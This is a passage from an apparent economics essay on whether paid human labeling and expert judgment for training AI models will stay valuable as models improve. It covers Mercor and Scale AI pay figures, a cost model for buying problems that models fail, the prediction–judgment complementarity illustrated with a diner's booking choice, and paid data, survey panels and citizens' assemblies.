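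Mechanical Turk also supplied other kinds of labels, so its closure doesn't clearly show that fact-estimating labels have lost their value. Its workers judged the school lunches and answered survey researchers' questions about themselves. Researchers can still get such answers from Prolific and other platforms. *Surge AI revenue, growth, and valuation* (Asplund, 2026) lists Prolific's revenue at $350 million a year.

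Cheap labeling also built a large part of the industry. Scale AI, another data company, says it has collected 15 billion human decisions and paid its contributors $1 billion. If both figures cover the same work, contributors earned an average of about 7 cents per decision. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that Mercor cut hourly pay for labeling work for Meta from $21 to $16 in late 2025. If so, pay for general labeling fell at a company whose experts were in great demand.

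### Why demand can peak just before it falls

Foody argues that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. According to Dagens PS, he told *Fast Company* that AI developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. Even if this shortage is real, it doesn't show that demand will last.

Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI. Dagens PS reports that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and sees the answer half an hour later. A problem the model can already solve is not much use for finding its weaknesses, so he has to write another.

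Suppose a developer wants 1,000 problems that its model can't solve, and pays experts $200 for each attempt (two hours at $100). The cost depends on how often the experts succeed:

cost of a useful problem = $200 / share of problems that the model fails

If the model fails half of the problems, a useful one costs $400, and the developer spends $400,000. When a better model fails only 5% of them, a useful problem costs $4,000 and the bill rises to $4 million, because the model is now almost as good as the experts. If the developer will pay at most $10,000 for a useful problem, it will stop buying once the failure rate drops below 2%. Anyone who looked only at its spending would have seen rapid growth until shortly before it stopped buying.

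Mercor does have an argument that this point is far away. Its *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage from existing AI tests. But Mercor counted only 29 tests, left out those the best models already pass, and limited the number for each field. It calls the results provisional and says an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. The lack of a test also doesn't show that models do a task badly.

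Mercor's forecasts suggest contractors will receive a smaller share of its revenue. 茄子 reports that Mercor's *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company expects 56% by 2030. Contractors could then receive at most 44% of revenue, compared with about two thirds now. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, which recreates business software for AI agents to practice in. Some researchers think these simulated environments could partly replace human feedback.

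Average pay can't settle the question either. Mercor's claimed average was $86 an hour in January (Fortune, 2026) and has since risen to $111. Experts may have become scarcer, or Mercor may employ fewer people in its low-paid jobs. For example, a company with 100 doctors at $150 an hour and 100 labelers at $20 would pay an average of $85. If it dismissed 70 of the labelers and cut pay to $140 for doctors and $18 for labelers, the average would rise to $112 even though both rates had fallen.

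Comparing the pay and hours for a single task, such as correcting answers about heart disease, with models' accuracy on that task over time would be more informative. If developers kept buying these corrections for years after models had overtaken cardiologists, Foody would be right about that task. Developers could also measure how long a dataset stays useful by training each new model twice, with and without the corrections they bought in 2026, and recording when the difference disappeared. Corrections of facts should stop helping once new models know those facts without them. Records of what particular users want might help for longer, until the users change their minds.

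### Judgment as a complement to prediction

Economists have a theoretical reason to expect that better models could make some human judgment more valuable. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) use "judgment" narrowly, to mean working out the *payoffs* of actions, or how much each result would be worth. In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state of the world. A machine can predict the state, but the person has to put effort into working out what the payoff would be in each state.

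Suppose the diner is booking a table for her birthday. An indoor table is worth $40 to her in any weather. A garden table is worth nothing if it rains, and the chance of rain is 50%. If it's dry, the garden table is worth either $70 or $20 to her, depending on how much she would mind the wasps. She hasn't thought about this yet, and the two values are equally likely.

Without a weather forecast, she has no reason to think about the wasps. Even if a dry garden is worth $70 to her, the chance of rain lowers the garden's average value to $35, so she books indoors whatever she concludes about them.

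A perfect forecast changes this. On a dry evening, she would now choose the garden without thinking, because it is worth $45 on average. But if she minds the wasps, she gets $20 instead of the $40 she would have had indoors. This happens on a quarter of all evenings, since half are dry and there is a 50% chance that she minds. If she works out her payoff first, she avoids that loss:

value of judgment = 1/4 × ($40 − $20) = $5

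The forecast raises the value of knowing her own payoffs from nothing to $5. If a forecast is available only with probability e, that value is $5 × e. If working out her payoffs costs her the equivalent of $3, it is worthwhile only if e is above 0.6. Agrawal and colleagues find that, as long as judgment isn't too difficult, prediction and judgment are *complements*, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

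Judgment can also lose value when prediction improves. Suppose a dry garden is worth either $90 or $50 to her. Without a forecast, these values fall to $45 and $25 on average. She would book indoors by default, which is worth $40, but if she realizes that the dry garden is worth $90, she books it and gains $5. There is a 50% chance of this, so thinking is worth $2.50. With a perfect forecast, she books the garden on every dry evening, because even $50 is more than $40, and thinking is worth nothing. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the same three economists, distinguishes hidden costs, like the wasps in the first case, from hidden opportunities, like the $90 garden.

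Both cases assume that nobody but the diner can work out her payoffs. Take the first case again, with the perfect forecast, and suppose that a model has learned from her earlier dinners whether the garden is worth $70 or $20 to her. It is right 98% of the time. If it wrongly says $70, she loses $20 by sitting outside, and if it wrongly says $20, she loses $30 by staying in. The average mistake costs $25 and matters only on dry evenings:

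value of judgment = 1/2 × 2% × $25 = $0.25

Thinking about the wasps herself is now worth 25 cents to her instead of $5. She is still the final authority on whether she enjoys the garden. Better predictions made her judgment more valuable, but only until they covered her payoffs too. The same can happen to people who write rubrics. A rubric records how much different features of an answer are worth, and developers use it to train models, so each rubric makes its writer's judgment a little easier to predict.

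Agrawal and colleagues add that when many states are possible, the effect of better prediction depends greatly on whether it allows machines to make the decision. If the diner books for herself, she only has to consider the weather in tonight's forecast. An automatic booking system might need her payoffs for every kind of weather in advance, unless it can predict her payoffs too.

### Informational value, authority and wages

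The *informational value* of an answer is how much it improves a decision. *Authority* is the power to settle or permit something by answering. A wage also depends on how many other people could do the work, and on whether some would do it without pay.

Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert it calls Victoria, who worked on a project for a leading AI developer. When the number of people on the project tripled, others took the tasks within seconds of them appearing. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed only three hours in total over her last two weeks. Her hours may have fallen because more people were available to do the work, rather than because her answers got worse.

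By contrast, only the diner can consent to the cashew sauce, yet the restaurant doesn't pay her to answer. She is a paying customer, and she answers because she wants a dinner she will enjoy. People give many such answers as customers, patients and citizens. An office worker asks for a cooler room to work in comfort, and a patient describes her knee pain so that the surgeon can help. Chatbot users who mark an answer as bad usually aren't paid either, although the developer may use their feedback to improve a product it sells.

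These answers also can't support a career the way expertise can. A lawyer can sell her knowledge of contracts to hundreds of clients, but the diner can only agree to nuts in her own meal or tell a surgeon how much her own knee hurts, and each answer takes her a few seconds. Her answers could therefore remain indispensable for as long as restaurants serve people and still not create any jobs.

### Payment for data, panels and deliberation

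Perhaps people give such answers away only because nobody has organized a market for them, though there are already some exceptions. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that Mercor was looking for founders or technology chiefs of startups who "can authorize access" to their company's code, and that a few had accepted. Mercor is paying for permission, which a better programmer couldn't give in place of the founder or technology chief. Micro1 recruits hundreds of people to record how they handle objects in their own homes, as training data for robots.

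Both examples involve data that a developer may need to buy only once. After enough people have recorded themselves loading a dishwasher, another recording adds little, even though each person still has the right to refuse. The sellers may also receive only a small share of the revenue from their data. According to Inc. Russia, Micro1 has a gross margin of 80% to 90% on data it can sell to several customers, which leaves at most a fifth of that revenue for the people who supplied it.

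Survey panels will probably keep paying people for their opinions, since only new answers can show whether a simulation is still accurate. But a panel needs many different people, and someone who answered surveys all day would no longer be typical of the public. Pew surveys its panel members so rarely that they can earn only a little money from it.

Public deliberation could employ more people. Courts pay jurors, and some governments pay members of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss a policy and make recommendations. An assembly of 100 people that meets for ten days requires 1,000 paid days, or between four and five full-time jobs for a year. If a country with 50 million adults paid each of them for five such days a year, the total would equal more than a million full-time jobs. The spending might be worthwhile if people want a larger part in public decisions,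 but five days' pay would not be enough to live on.

A few people earn a living from authority. A company pays its managers partly to decide what counts as good work, and a city pays its mayor to make decisions for the residents. The owners and voters who gave them this authority may want a person in the job even if a model could predict every decision. If each company has its own standards, as Foody argues, somebody will probably have to set them. But one manager can set the standard for thousands of AI agents, so a company that replaces most of its staff with agents may also need fewer managers.
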